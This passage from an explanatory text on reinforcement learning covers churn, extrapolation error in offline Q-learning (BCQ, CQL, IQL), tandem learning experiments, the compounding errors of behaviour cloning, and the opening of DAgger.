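| ε = 0.01 | Standard performance | Sometimes worse |
| ε = 0 | Good performance in many games | Often collapses |

Either source of variety was often enough on its own, but removing both was usually disastrous. Even the DoubleDQN agents with ε = 0 began with the usual period of declining random exploration, which lasted for the first 2% of training.

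Churn may also explore more coherently than ε-greedy behaviour, where the next greedy action often undoes a random one. But Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions whose estimated values are already close to the best. It is therefore less reliable at getting the agent to try an action it badly underrates. They note that random actions can help an agent that is stuck.

Churn continued at a similar rate when the researchers trained on a fixed data distribution and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns, so neither shifting data nor bootstrapping was the main explanation. It dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They concluded that the most likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a network in which any update can affect every state.

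Later work suggests that agents have more churn than they need. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) argues that accidental changes in value estimates distort later targets, which cause more accidental changes. Its method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of data at each update and penalises changes to the network's outputs on that batch. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari-style games, DoubleDQN learned faster and scored higher with CHAIN, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

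This seems compatible with the idea that churn is useful, because an agent can evidently lose much of its churn and still explore enough. Schaul and colleagues had found that refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the exploration benefit. Tang and Berseth also tested CHAIN offline, where exploration cannot affect the result. Across six maze datasets, the average score of an offline method called IQL rose from 57 to 61 when they penalised changes in its values, and to 62 when they penalised changes in its policy. Each version did worse than plain IQL on one dataset, so the gain is modest, but it suggests that churn can harm learning apart from any effect on exploration.

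The harm may increase when the task keeps changing. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn gets worse as agents lose their ability to adapt to new tasks. A version of CHAIN for this setting improved learning in four families of environments, including MinAtar and the Procgen video games. Schaul and colleagues had hoped for a separate, controllable way to get the exploration that churn provides, so that researchers could stabilise learning without reducing the variety of the agent's data.

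## Why can a Q-function fail on data that another agent collected?

An offline learner never tries the actions it overrates, so it gets no corrective feedback. If its Q-function overrates an action missing from the data, the error remains until someone uses the finished policy.

### An action the expert never takes

The expert's data from the corridor contain no example of "exit". A tabular Q-learner whose entries start at zero can still learn the optimal policy from them, because its estimate for "forward" rises to 1 in every state while "exit" stays at zero. However, the data do not constrain the value that a neural network outputs for "exit".

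Suppose the network outputs 1.2 for "exit" in state 6, where the true value is 0.1, and sensible values elsewhere. The training target for "forward" in state 5 is the highest estimate in state 6, which is now 1.2 instead of 1. Bootstrapping then carries the 1.2 back to state 1. The trained agent therefore estimates a return of 1.2 at the start, although no policy can earn more than 1. It walks to state 6, exits and earns 0.1. The training loss does not reveal the error, because the estimate for every state-action pair in the data matches its target exactly.

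An output of 0.5 would also have been wrong, but the agent would still have gone forward. Taking the maximum favors overestimates, so the risk grows with the number of unseen actions. If each of the ten "exit" values had an independent 10% chance of exceeding 1, the agent would have a 65% chance of leaving early.

Optimistic starting values, which helped the online agent in the corridor, are harmful here. If an agent starts with every table entry at 2 and learns only from the expert's data, its entries for "exit" stay at 2, and it never completes the corridor.

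Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and traced it to three causes. The data may lack an action altogether, as in the corridor. They may contain too few examples of an action whose results vary, so the learner misjudges what usually follows. Training also weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the network may be inaccurate for the pairs that the learned policy prefers.

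Their experiments used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions in which a second network learns to output the action that the Q-function rates highest. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they trained an offline DDPG learner on three kinds of data: the full history of a DDPG agent that explored with heavy noise, the growing replay buffer of an agent learning at the same time, and a million transitions from a trained expert. In every case the offline learner did much worse than the agent that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the expert's data, it soon learned to choose actions the expert did not take, as in the corridor.

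### Three ways to limit the error

Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). In its tabular form, the maximum covers only actions that the data contain for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], where the data contain (s′, a′)

The same restriction applies to the policy. In state 6 of the corridor, the only recorded action is "forward", so no target uses the value of 1.2 and the agent never acts on it.

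With continuous actions, the data rarely contain exactly the same action twice. The deep version of BCQ therefore trains a generative model, G, to produce actions similar to those in the data. It draws n candidates, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest value:

π(s) = the highest-valued of the actions a_i + ξ(s, a_i), where a_1, …, a_n come from G(s)

Here ξ is a learned adjustment no larger than Φ. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ resembles behaviour cloning, and as n and Φ increase it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, including one where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time. Plain behaviour cloning did better than BCQ on clean expert data.

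Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps unseen actions in the maximum but pushes their estimates down. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. For discrete actions, a common version is:

loss = α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] + ½ × average of [ Q(s, a_data) − target ]²

The sum runs over all actions in state s, a_data is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term log Σ exp Q is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when the network's estimate for some other action is higher than its estimate for the recorded one. A margin loss on demonstrations, which requires the expert's action to beat the others by a set amount, has a similar effect. In state 6, where the estimates are 1 for "forward" and 1.2 for "exit", the penalty pushes "exit"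 down and "forward" up with equal force. The squared error keeps "forward" near its target but does not constrain "exit", so the estimate for "exit" falls until "forward" is clearly ahead.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, this kind of penalty keeps the estimated value of a policy at or below its true value. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that the behaviour policy has a nonzero chance of taking every action, which is not true of the corridor's expert. In their experiments, CQL often achieved final returns two to five times higher than earlier offline methods did.

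Levine and colleagues warn that the penalty tends to make estimates too low. In a simulated robot task with two cubes, the 2026 paper *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that raising α at first reduced the share of actions outside the data and improved success. But according to the paper, a stronger penalty can lower Q-values for all actions and shrink the differences between them, which the policy relies on.

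Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an unseen action during training. It learns a separate value V(s) for each state, using only recorded actions:

loss for V = average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

loss for Q = average of [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]²

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to actions whose value exceeds V(s), which moves V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action. This weighted average is called an expectile. The loss for Q still uses an ordinary average, so a lucky transition does not make an action look good.

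Data from a random agent in the corridor show the effect of τ because they contain both actions about equally often in each state. At τ = 0.5, the exact calculated value of "forward" in the first state is 0.1018, the same as under random play. At τ = 0.9, it is about 0.45, which is still well below the true optimum of 1 but much easier to distinguish from the 0.1 for "exit".

To obtain a policy, IQL clones the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where β controls how strongly it favours better actions. On the expert's data, the value of 1.2 for "exit" cannot affect the training of IQL's Q-function, but a policy that acted greedily on that Q-function would still choose "exit" in state 6. Weighted cloning goes forward because the data contains no other action to copy there.

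Kostrikov and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning (IQL) made its clearest gains in mazes where the agent had to join parts of several poor trajectories into a good one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that an offline learner can improve without maximising over actions the data do not support. IQL is still in use, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds on it to train a newer kind of generative policy.

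### What the data must contain

Fujimoto and colleagues show that, with a tabular Q-function in a deterministic environment, the data determine a policy's value without error, whatever the rewards are, if and only if the policy uses only recorded state-action pairs. One example of each pair is enough. If the data consist of complete episodes, tabular BCQ converges to the best policy that uses only recorded pairs, which is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the data.

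This requires far less of the data than Watkins and Dayan's theorem, but it guarantees less, because the best policy within the data may be far from the best policy overall. If actions have random results, the learner may also need infinitely many examples to estimate the probabilities of those results exactly.

Function approximation makes the conditions harder to satisfy. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) cites a 2020 result by Wang and colleagues that simple notions of state coverage may not be enough for efficient offline learning, even with linear functions and a strong form of realizability. Realizability is the assumption that the learner's model class can represent the target exactly.

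### Two learners, one stream of data

Ostrovski and colleagues based their main experiment on a 1963 psychology study. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled the movement. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

In a reinforcement-learning experiment called tandem learning, an active DoubleDQN agent learns by playing an Atari game. A passive agent with the same design but different initial weights trains on exactly the same batches in the same order, and plays only during evaluation. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse, even though the active agent had learned successfully from the same data.

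After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited, on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions the active agent preferred, but less so for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and this worsened as training continued.

Bootstrapping from its own poor estimates seems to explain only a small part of the passive agent's failure. Ostrovski and colleagues gave it the active agent's targets, so that both networks received identical inputs and labels. The overestimation disappeared, but the performance gap shrank only slightly, and the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

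A "forked" version removed the difference in initial weights as well. The researchers trained one agent for part of the usual time and then made an exact copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the data the original produced. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good policy and trained on data from that same policy. When the copy instead trained on a frozen replay buffer, which held data from a series of recent policies, the decline was slower but still severe.

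Ostrovski and colleagues then repeated the forked test with SARSA, which doesn't use Q-learning's maximum, and with a network trained to predict observed returns, which involves no bootstrapping. Both times, the network fitted the common actions well but misjudged the rare ones, and the resulting policy failed just as badly. They conclude that the underlying cause is the network generalising wrongly to actions the data seldom contain, a problem that bootstrapping amplifies but does not cause.

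Further experiments, most of them on four Atari games or a few simple control tasks, support this explanation:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Active agent takes more random actions | Smaller gap between the agents |
| Game sometimes repeats the previous action | Little change in the gap |
| Passive agent has a larger replay buffer | Slower decline, but still a large gap |
| Passive agent makes more updates on the same data | Worse passive performance |
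| Wider networks | Smaller gap |
| Deeper networks | Larger gap |
| Passive agent trains only the output layer and shares the rest | No gap |

Random actions by the agent add examples of actions it would otherwise avoid, whereas randomness in the game does not. The researchers think wider networks help because they are under less pressure to treat different actions alike. They speculate that deeper networks favour simpler solutions, which may generalise too broadly.

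The gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of each training batch came from the passive agent's own play, and it disappeared when half did. Even a small share helps because the passive agent's own play concentrates on the actions it overrates.

### The same test with a world model

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3 on 31 robot-control and simple game tasks. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. It also estimates state values, but it does not choose actions by maximising a Q-function, so the study tests whether the problem extends beyond Q-learning.

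One experiment compared three agents. The active agent collected its own data, and the tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent sampled from the active agent's complete replay buffer from the start of training. The tandem and passive agents generally did worse than the active one, and the tandem agent usually did worst. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first because it had high-reward episodes immediately, but its performance was often unstable.

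In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median location on its final route appeared 650 times in its training data, compared with 55 times for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. Chen and colleagues describe a cycle in which a bad action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the model's predictions are worse, which leads to more bad actions. Giving the offline agents the active agent's world model did not always close the performance gap, so the policy was also part of the problem.

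Training on expert data alone made the passive agent worse. The "expert" data came from the second half of the active agent's replay buffer, after that agent had learned a good deal, not from human demonstrators. These data covered only certain ways of doing the task and contained fewer of the states that the passive agent's policy reached when it went wrong.

Chen and colleagues trained an agent to explore by seeking out situations in which several predictive models disagreed. Passive agents trained on its data generally outperformed it, and in some tasks they matched an online agent trained for the task itself. But on two hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run and making a robot arm pick up and place an object, pure exploration data were much worse than task data because they contained too much irrelevant behaviour. For the running robot, data collected with an equal mix of task and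 exploration rewards gave better results than task data alone.

The passive agent also matched the active agent's performance when it collected an extra 10% of data itself on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues then let it collect data only when its world model made unusually large errors on its own test episodes. It performed similarly with an average of 5.67% extra data. Among the examples they highlight, the amount ranged from 0.5% in Space Invaders to 9.8% in the pick-and-place task. These percentages cover only the data added to training. The agent also had to act in four test episodes at every check, or about 800 over a full run, so its total interaction was greater.

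### When fixed data are enough

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a much more hopeful conclusion about Atari. They saved all the transitions that DQN agents experienced while learning 60 games, about 50 million per run, and trained new agents on them. None of the new agents had a mechanism to keep its policy close to the data.

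| Offline agent | Median score (fully trained online DQN = 100%) | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

QR-DQN estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean, and REM trains random mixtures of many Q-estimates. In tests on five games, both methods performed about as well as online DQN in most cases when trained on a random 10% of the trajectories. With 1%, performance collapsed.

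Agarwal and colleagues' results differ from the tandem results partly because their agents learned from more varied data. Their agents could sample from a whole training run, from the first random moves to the final policy, so the data included the consequences of many actions that a good player avoids. A tandem learner could sample only the latest million transitions, which came from fairly similar policies. Consistent with this explanation, Ostrovski and colleagues found that a larger replay buffer helped, though it mostly delayed the decline.

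The two studies also measured success differently. Agarwal and colleagues tested their agents in the games throughout training and reported the best performance. They acknowledged that scores fell with further training, and that someone working offline could not run such tests to decide when to stop. Large, varied datasets can therefore produce a very good policy without making training stable.

Smaller datasets can also work if they are collected for variety. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) proposes ExORL, a framework in which an agent first explores without a task reward. The researchers then add rewards for a chosen task to the stored transitions and train a new agent offline. They tried nine ways of exploring, including purely random actions, and usually collected a million transitions with each.

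On these data, TD3 usually matched or beat CQL and two other offline methods, although TD3, an improved version of DDPG, has no protection against extrapolation error. One of the other methods was TD3+BC, which adds a behaviour-cloning term to TD3. TD3+BC did best, however, on the replay buffer of an agent trained for the task at hand. Keeping the policy close to the data helps when the data show competent behaviour but hurts when they show aimless exploration.

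Exploratory data were also easier to reuse. Across four tasks for a simulated walking robot, agents trained on them performed 106% better on average than agents trained on data from an agent that had learned only to stand. Yarats and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of data, keeping the total at a million transitions. On new tasks, TD3 did almost as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%.

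More exploration did not always produce better data. In a reaching task with a robot arm, random actions produced more useful data than any dedicated exploration method, because those methods drove the arm into positions far from the targets. For Cheetah, the simulated running robot, the resulting policies were well short of optimal, probably because the data included too few examples of fast running. As in Chen and colleagues' study, the data had to include both mistakes and enough good behaviour to learn from.

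### Long tasks and the state of offline Q-learning in 2026

Training can fail even when the data have good coverage. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks. They checked that similar data were sufficient for simpler versions of the tasks, and removed test goals that might require the agent to generalise beyond the data. IQL and three other standard methods still levelled off far below full success, and all four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem.

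Park and colleagues attribute much of this failure to bootstrapping over long horizons. To isolate the effect, they used a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered every state-action pair, so the Q-function didn't have to extrapolate to missing actions. The errors in one-step Q-learning still grew with distance from the end of the chain. Targets that used 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping were much more accurate.

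Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive an approximate formula for this error. If L is the average squared mismatch between an estimate and its one-step target, and the mismatches are random and only weakly related, the typical error at the start of an episode is:

√(H × L)

With a typical mismatch of 0.1, the accumulated error is 1 over 100 steps and 6.4 over 4,096 steps. Using n observed rewards in the target reduces this build-up, but it biases the target if the behaviour policy made mistakes during those n steps, because the target then reflects the reward lost through those mistakes.

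At each step, HQL continues along the recorded trajectory only if the Q-function gives the recorded action at least as high a value as the best of several actions drawn from a model of the behaviour policy. Otherwise it bootstraps immediately. As in BCQ, drawing the alternatives from a model of the data limits how far the learner strays from the data. About 77% of the targets used just one observed reward, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right moments to use more than one.

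On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL reached an average success rate of 40% after offline training and 74% after another million steps in the environment. The average for Q-chunking, which treats several consecutive actions as one decision, rose from 21% to 45%. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, HQL's success rate rose from 1% to 87%. The second phase also included more training, so the agent's own data may not account for all of the improvement, but the best methods of 2026 still gained a great deal from acting in the environment.

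Extrapolation error also affects newer types of policy. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines policies that gradually turn random noise into an action, using the Q-function to steer the process towards higher values. One steering method produced actions unlike any in the data, which did not perform well despite their high estimated values. HQL also protects only partly against this error because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it decides whether to continue along a trajectory using the Q-function's own ranking of the actions, which may be wrong.

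## Why does a policy that copies an expert drift away from the expert's states?

Behaviour cloning avoids extrapolation error by fitting the expert's actions directly instead of estimating values. In the corridor, a cloned policy that exactly fits a single expert episode earns the full reward of 1 without estimating the value of "exit".

A policy that copies an expert imperfectly may take a wrong action, which changes the state it faces next. The expert's data may contain nothing like that state, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from the expert's states. This is called policy-induced shift, and it can happen even when the policy copies the expert very accurately on the expert's own states. A spam filter doesn't have this problem, because misjudging one email doesn't change the kind of email it receives next.

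### A van that learned to steer

Researchers met this problem as early as the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes a three-layer network that took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a steering direction. The first version learned from simulated pictures of roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* presents a later version that learned in under five minutes by watching a human driver.

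Pomerleau notes in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that a driver who keeps the van in the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. The driver could swerve on purpose to demonstrate this, but the network would then have to learn the recovery without learning to swerve.

Pomerleau generated the missing examples in software. He shifted and rotated each camera image so that the van appeared off-centre or pointing the wrong way, and changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van back. The network could then learn to recover from positions the van had never been in.

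This works for road-following because a small sideways move changes the picture in a predictable way and the right correction is easy to calculate. Inventing the view and the correct response would be much harder for a robot arm that has just knocked over a cup.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses a driving video game to rule out some simpler explanations for the failure. The learner fitted a linear model to predict a person's steering from screen images. The model was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out examples was close to its training error, so it was not overfitting. The learner still drove off the track three or four times per lap, and adding more demonstration data never brought that rate close to zero.

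### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the H steps of an episode. Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The classical bound then takes three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner takes the same actions as the expert, so it visits the same states with the same probabilities.
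2. The chance that it makes a mistake at some point in the episode is therefore at most the sum of its error rates at the individual steps, which is εH.
3. A mistake can cost at most the reward for the whole episode, which is H.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives:

expert's expected return − learner's expected return ≤ εH × H = εH²

If each mistake lost only one step's reward, the total loss would be about εH. The additional factor of H is there because one mistake can lose the reward from every later step too.

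Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established this quadratic bound, and they also gave a small example in which the loss really does grow that fast. The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* work through a three-state problem of this kind with discounting. With a fixed horizon instead, it runs as follows:

- In the start state, the expert's action leads to a good state and the other action leads to a bad one.
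- The good state pays 1 at every step, and the expert stays there.
- The bad state pays nothing. The expert never visits it, so the learner has no data from it, and it happens to pick an action that keeps it there.

Suppose the learner copies the expert perfectly in the good state but goes wrong in the start state with probability εH. The start state accounts for one of the H steps, so the average error rate on the expert's states is still ε. The expected loss is εH × (H − 1), which is nearly εH².

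With episodes of H = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.1%, the learner goes wrong at the first step in 10% of episodes and loses 99 steps' reward each time. The average loss is 9.9 steps' reward per episode, although the error rate amounts to only 0.1 mistakes per episode. With ε = 1%, the learner would earn nothing in any episode and still agree with the expert on 99% of the expert's states.

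### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Mistakes usually do less damage than this because they do not all fall at the first step. Suppose the learner has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the learner gets no reward from its first mistake onward, the average number of steps lost is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t for t = 1 to 100, which is about 37. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose one step on average.

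| Horizon | Chance of at least one mistake | Average steps lost if the first mistake is final | Average steps lost if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 901 | 10 |

When an episode lengthens from 10 steps to 100, unrecoverable mistakes cause about 70 times as much loss. The growth then slows, because a learner cannot lose more steps than the episode contains.

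Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that falls between these extremes. A model predicts a sequence one item at a time and has an error rate of ε when it sees the correct previous item. In use, it sees its own previous output instead. The formula for its expected number of mistakes matches a case where each output has two possible values and an error carries forward until a second error cancels it. With ε = 1% and 100 items, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes.

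So we can't predict performance well from ε on the expert's states without also knowing what happens after a mistake. A human driver can steer back from the edge of the road, but the cloned policy has no examples of how to do this.

More demonstrations help by reducing ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the standard result for a learner that chooses from a finite set of policies. It assumes realizability, so one of those policies is the expert's. With n expert trajectories, ε is at most on the order of:

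log(number of policies) / n

Combined with the εH² bound, this means that doubling the horizon can require four times as many trajectories for the same total loss. In the worst case, the extra examples in longer trajectories don't offset this increase, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another.

The bound is tight for this simple form of cloning, but it does not apply to every learner that uses only demonstrations. Foster and colleagues remove the quadratic growth in important cases by changing the loss function, but with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially. The bound also falls to εHR if the total return cannot exceed R. In the corridor, R is 1, and a clone with a 1% chance of exiting at each step loses only about 0.09 of its expected return.

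### Copying actions or learning values from the same demonstrations

Behavioral cloning doesn't use rewards. If the demonstrations include them, an offline value-based learner could train on the same data and might learn which of the expert's actions mattered. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) investigated when this is worth doing in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. Their theory covers tasks where the total return is at most 1, such as those where the agent succeeds or fails once per episode.

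The comparison depends on how closely the data match an optimal policy. For every state-action pair, they divide how often the optimal policy uses it by how often it appears in the data. The largest of these ratios is C. If the data come from an optimal policy under the same conditions, C = 1. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds on lost return are:

cloning: (C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N

conservative offline learning: √(C × S × H/N) + C × S × H/N

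Here S is the number of states, N is the number of transitions in the data, and H is 1/(1 − γ). More data shrinks both terms for the offline learner but only the second term for cloning, because a cloned policy copies the demonstrator's faults no matter how many examples it has.

When C = 1, value learning has no general advantage over cloning. Kumar and colleagues proved that any learner can lose on the order of S × H/N in the worst case, and cloning comes within logarithmic factors of that. All of the clone's losses come from states missing from the data, and an offline value learner has no better basis for choosing an action in those states. This fits Fujimoto and colleagues' earlier result that plain cloning beat BCQ on clean expert data.

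Even a small departure from C = 1 can favor value learning over cloning. This can happen when episodes start in different places in deployment, even if the expert behaved perfectly. Value learning may also have an advantage when only a few states are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to the door, but it has to line up carefully with the doorway. Rewards can show the learner that most actions in the open room are good enough, whereas a clone tries to reproduce the expert's exact mixture of actions everywhere. Cliff walking is the opposite case, because one wrong step can be disastrous almost anywhere along the edge.

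The proof for critical states assumes that they take up no more than about one step per episode and that the data contain every action in every state a minimum number of times. Real demonstrations seldom come close to meeting the second condition, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how common it is.

### Why a worse demonstrator can supply better data

Suppose the corridor's expert now exits by mistake 10% of the time in each state. In 100 episodes, the data would contain about 35 complete runs and some exits from every state, including about four from the tenth. A clone that reproduces these action frequencies also finishes only 35% of its episodes, for an average return of 0.41. Because the data include both actions in every state, a tabular Q-learner can learn where each one leads, and it goes forward every time, for a return of 1.

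Cloning only the most common action in each state would also solve this problem, unless the demonstrator usually made the same mistake there.

Kumar and colleagues argue that such noisy-expert data can be better for offline learning than an equal amount of perfect data. The noise takes the demonstrator off the usual path, so the data include what happens there and how to return. If the data give enough weight to every state-action pair that the optimal policy uses often, their bound for offline learning grows with √H, compared with H for cloning on expert data. These bounds are useful only as growth rates. No policy can lose more than 1 in this setting, so a bound of √H does not by itself rule out complete failure, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

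They compared cloning with CQL on simulated robot-arm tasks, using scripted experts and datasets of equal size. Success rates were as follows:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL before tuning, expert data | CQL after tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

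The noisy data made a far larger difference than tuning, even though it included failed attempts. On seven Atari games, CQL also did much better with noisy-expert data than cloning did with expert data.

The results were closer with expert data alone. The full comparison covered 11 datasets, including mazes for a four-legged robot and human demonstrations with a simulated hand. CQL scored below cloning on nine of them before tuning and above it on eight after tuning, though some of those eight gaps were well within the margin of error. Cloning still scored higher on human demonstrations of opening a door, with 86.3% against 79.1% for tuned CQL.

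The researchers tuned using only the dataset, with no trial runs in the environment, but judged cloning by its best checkpoint during training. A practitioner who runs CQL with default settings on good demonstrations will probably still do worse than one who clones them.

Changing the starting positions had roughly the predicted effect. In the medium-sized maze, tuned CQL reached 55.9% on ordinary expert data and cloning reached 53.2%. When the demonstrations started from more varied positions, CQL rose to 67.0% but cloning only to 55.2%. Neither method exceeded 6% in the large maze with either kind of data.

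Some methods fall between plain cloning and full offline learning. One clones only the trajectories with the highest returns, which removes poor demonstrations but leaves less data. Another learns the demonstrator's Q-function and uses it to improve the cloned policy once. In small grid worlds, this single improvement beat plain cloning when starting positions changed, but full offline learning did better than both. Repeated improvement matters most when the learner has to join good parts of several failed attempts.

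### Human, scripted and trained experts

A demonstrator may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or an agent that has already learned the task. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best learning method for one kind of demonstrator is also the best for another. The researchers trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They ran about 200 trials with different settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the differences than in smaller studies.

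Omi and colleagues call the policy that generated a dataset the "expert", however well it performed. They grouped the 57 continuous-control datasets by source and ranked the algorithms within each group.

| Source of the trajectories | Datasets | Leading algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Scripted controllers or planners | 8 | BCQ |
| People | 7 | ACT |
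| A planner combined with a trained agent | 6 | ACT |
| Wholly or partly cloned policies | 4 | Decision Transformer |

ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) is an imitation method that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. Its designers intended this to reduce compounding errors, because a policy that commits to ten actions at once makes only ten decisions in a 100-step task. ACT had the best overall results in continuous control. On human data, an imitation method designed for demonstrators who do the same thing in several ways came second, while IQL was much less competitive than on data from trained agents.

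To compare whole rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They ranked algorithms first by average score after dropping the top and bottom quarters, and then by average shortfall from the demonstrator's score. Across the ten pairs of sources, τ ranged from −0.07 to 0.47 by the first measure, with an average of 0.173, and from −0.16 to 0.60 by the second, with an average of 0.164.

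Small groups of datasets would produce unstable rankings whatever their source, so the study also formed random groups of the same sizes. The average τ between their rankings was about 0.26. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs. If there are no ties, two rankings with a τ of 0.17 agree on the order of about 26 pairs, and two with a τ of 0.26 agree on about 28. Rankings therefore transfer poorly between experts, but much of the disagreement would remain even if the source made no difference.

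The task also varies in this comparison. BCQ leads both on scripted data and on a set of simple maze tasks, and IQL has the highest trimmed mean score both on data from trained agents and on a standard set of simulated robots. The task may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of the expert.

The choice of task may also help explain why CQL, which often beat cloning in Kumar and colleagues' tests, came last in continuous control here. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause, because Omi and colleagues got similar results when they ran the original CQL code on their own datasets. On Atari, cloning only the best trajectories came first, plain cloning second and CQL third.

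## How does DAgger train a learner on the states it reaches itself?

In DAgger, the expert labels states that the learner has reached, which supplies the recovery examples that a cloned policy lacks. DAgger grew out of two methods in Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work, where they also established the quadratic bound for cloning.

### From Forward Training to DAgger

Forward Training learns a separate policy for each step of an episode. The first policy learns to copy the expert's action at step 1. The second learns from what the expert does in the states that the first policy reaches. The third learns from the expert's actions in the states that the first two reach, and so on to the last step. Every policy trains on the same distribution of states that it will face in use, including states that follow an earlier policy's mistake. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and training can't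 stop early because the later steps would have no policy.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) works for any horizon. It starts with the expert choosing every action. Each round trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture of policies reaches, then shifts some probability from the expert to the new policy. After n rounds, the expert chooses each action with probability (1 − α)^n, where α sets how fast this probability falls. At the end, SMILe removes the expert and picks one of the learned policies at random at every step.

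SMILe keeps its weakest policies in the mixture. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first learned policy still chooses 11% of the actions, while the newest chooses only 1.5%. That first policy is trained by ordinary behavioral cloning, which SMILe was meant to improve on.

Ross and colleagues, who presented DAgger at a conference in 2011, replaced the mixture with a single policy and a growing dataset:

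1. In the first round the expert acts. The states and the expert's actions form the initial dataset, and the learner clones them.
2. In round i, the expert and the learner share control. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner's latest policy chooses it.
3. The expert labels every state they visit with the action it would take there, whichever of them acted.
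4. These labelled states join the dataset, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
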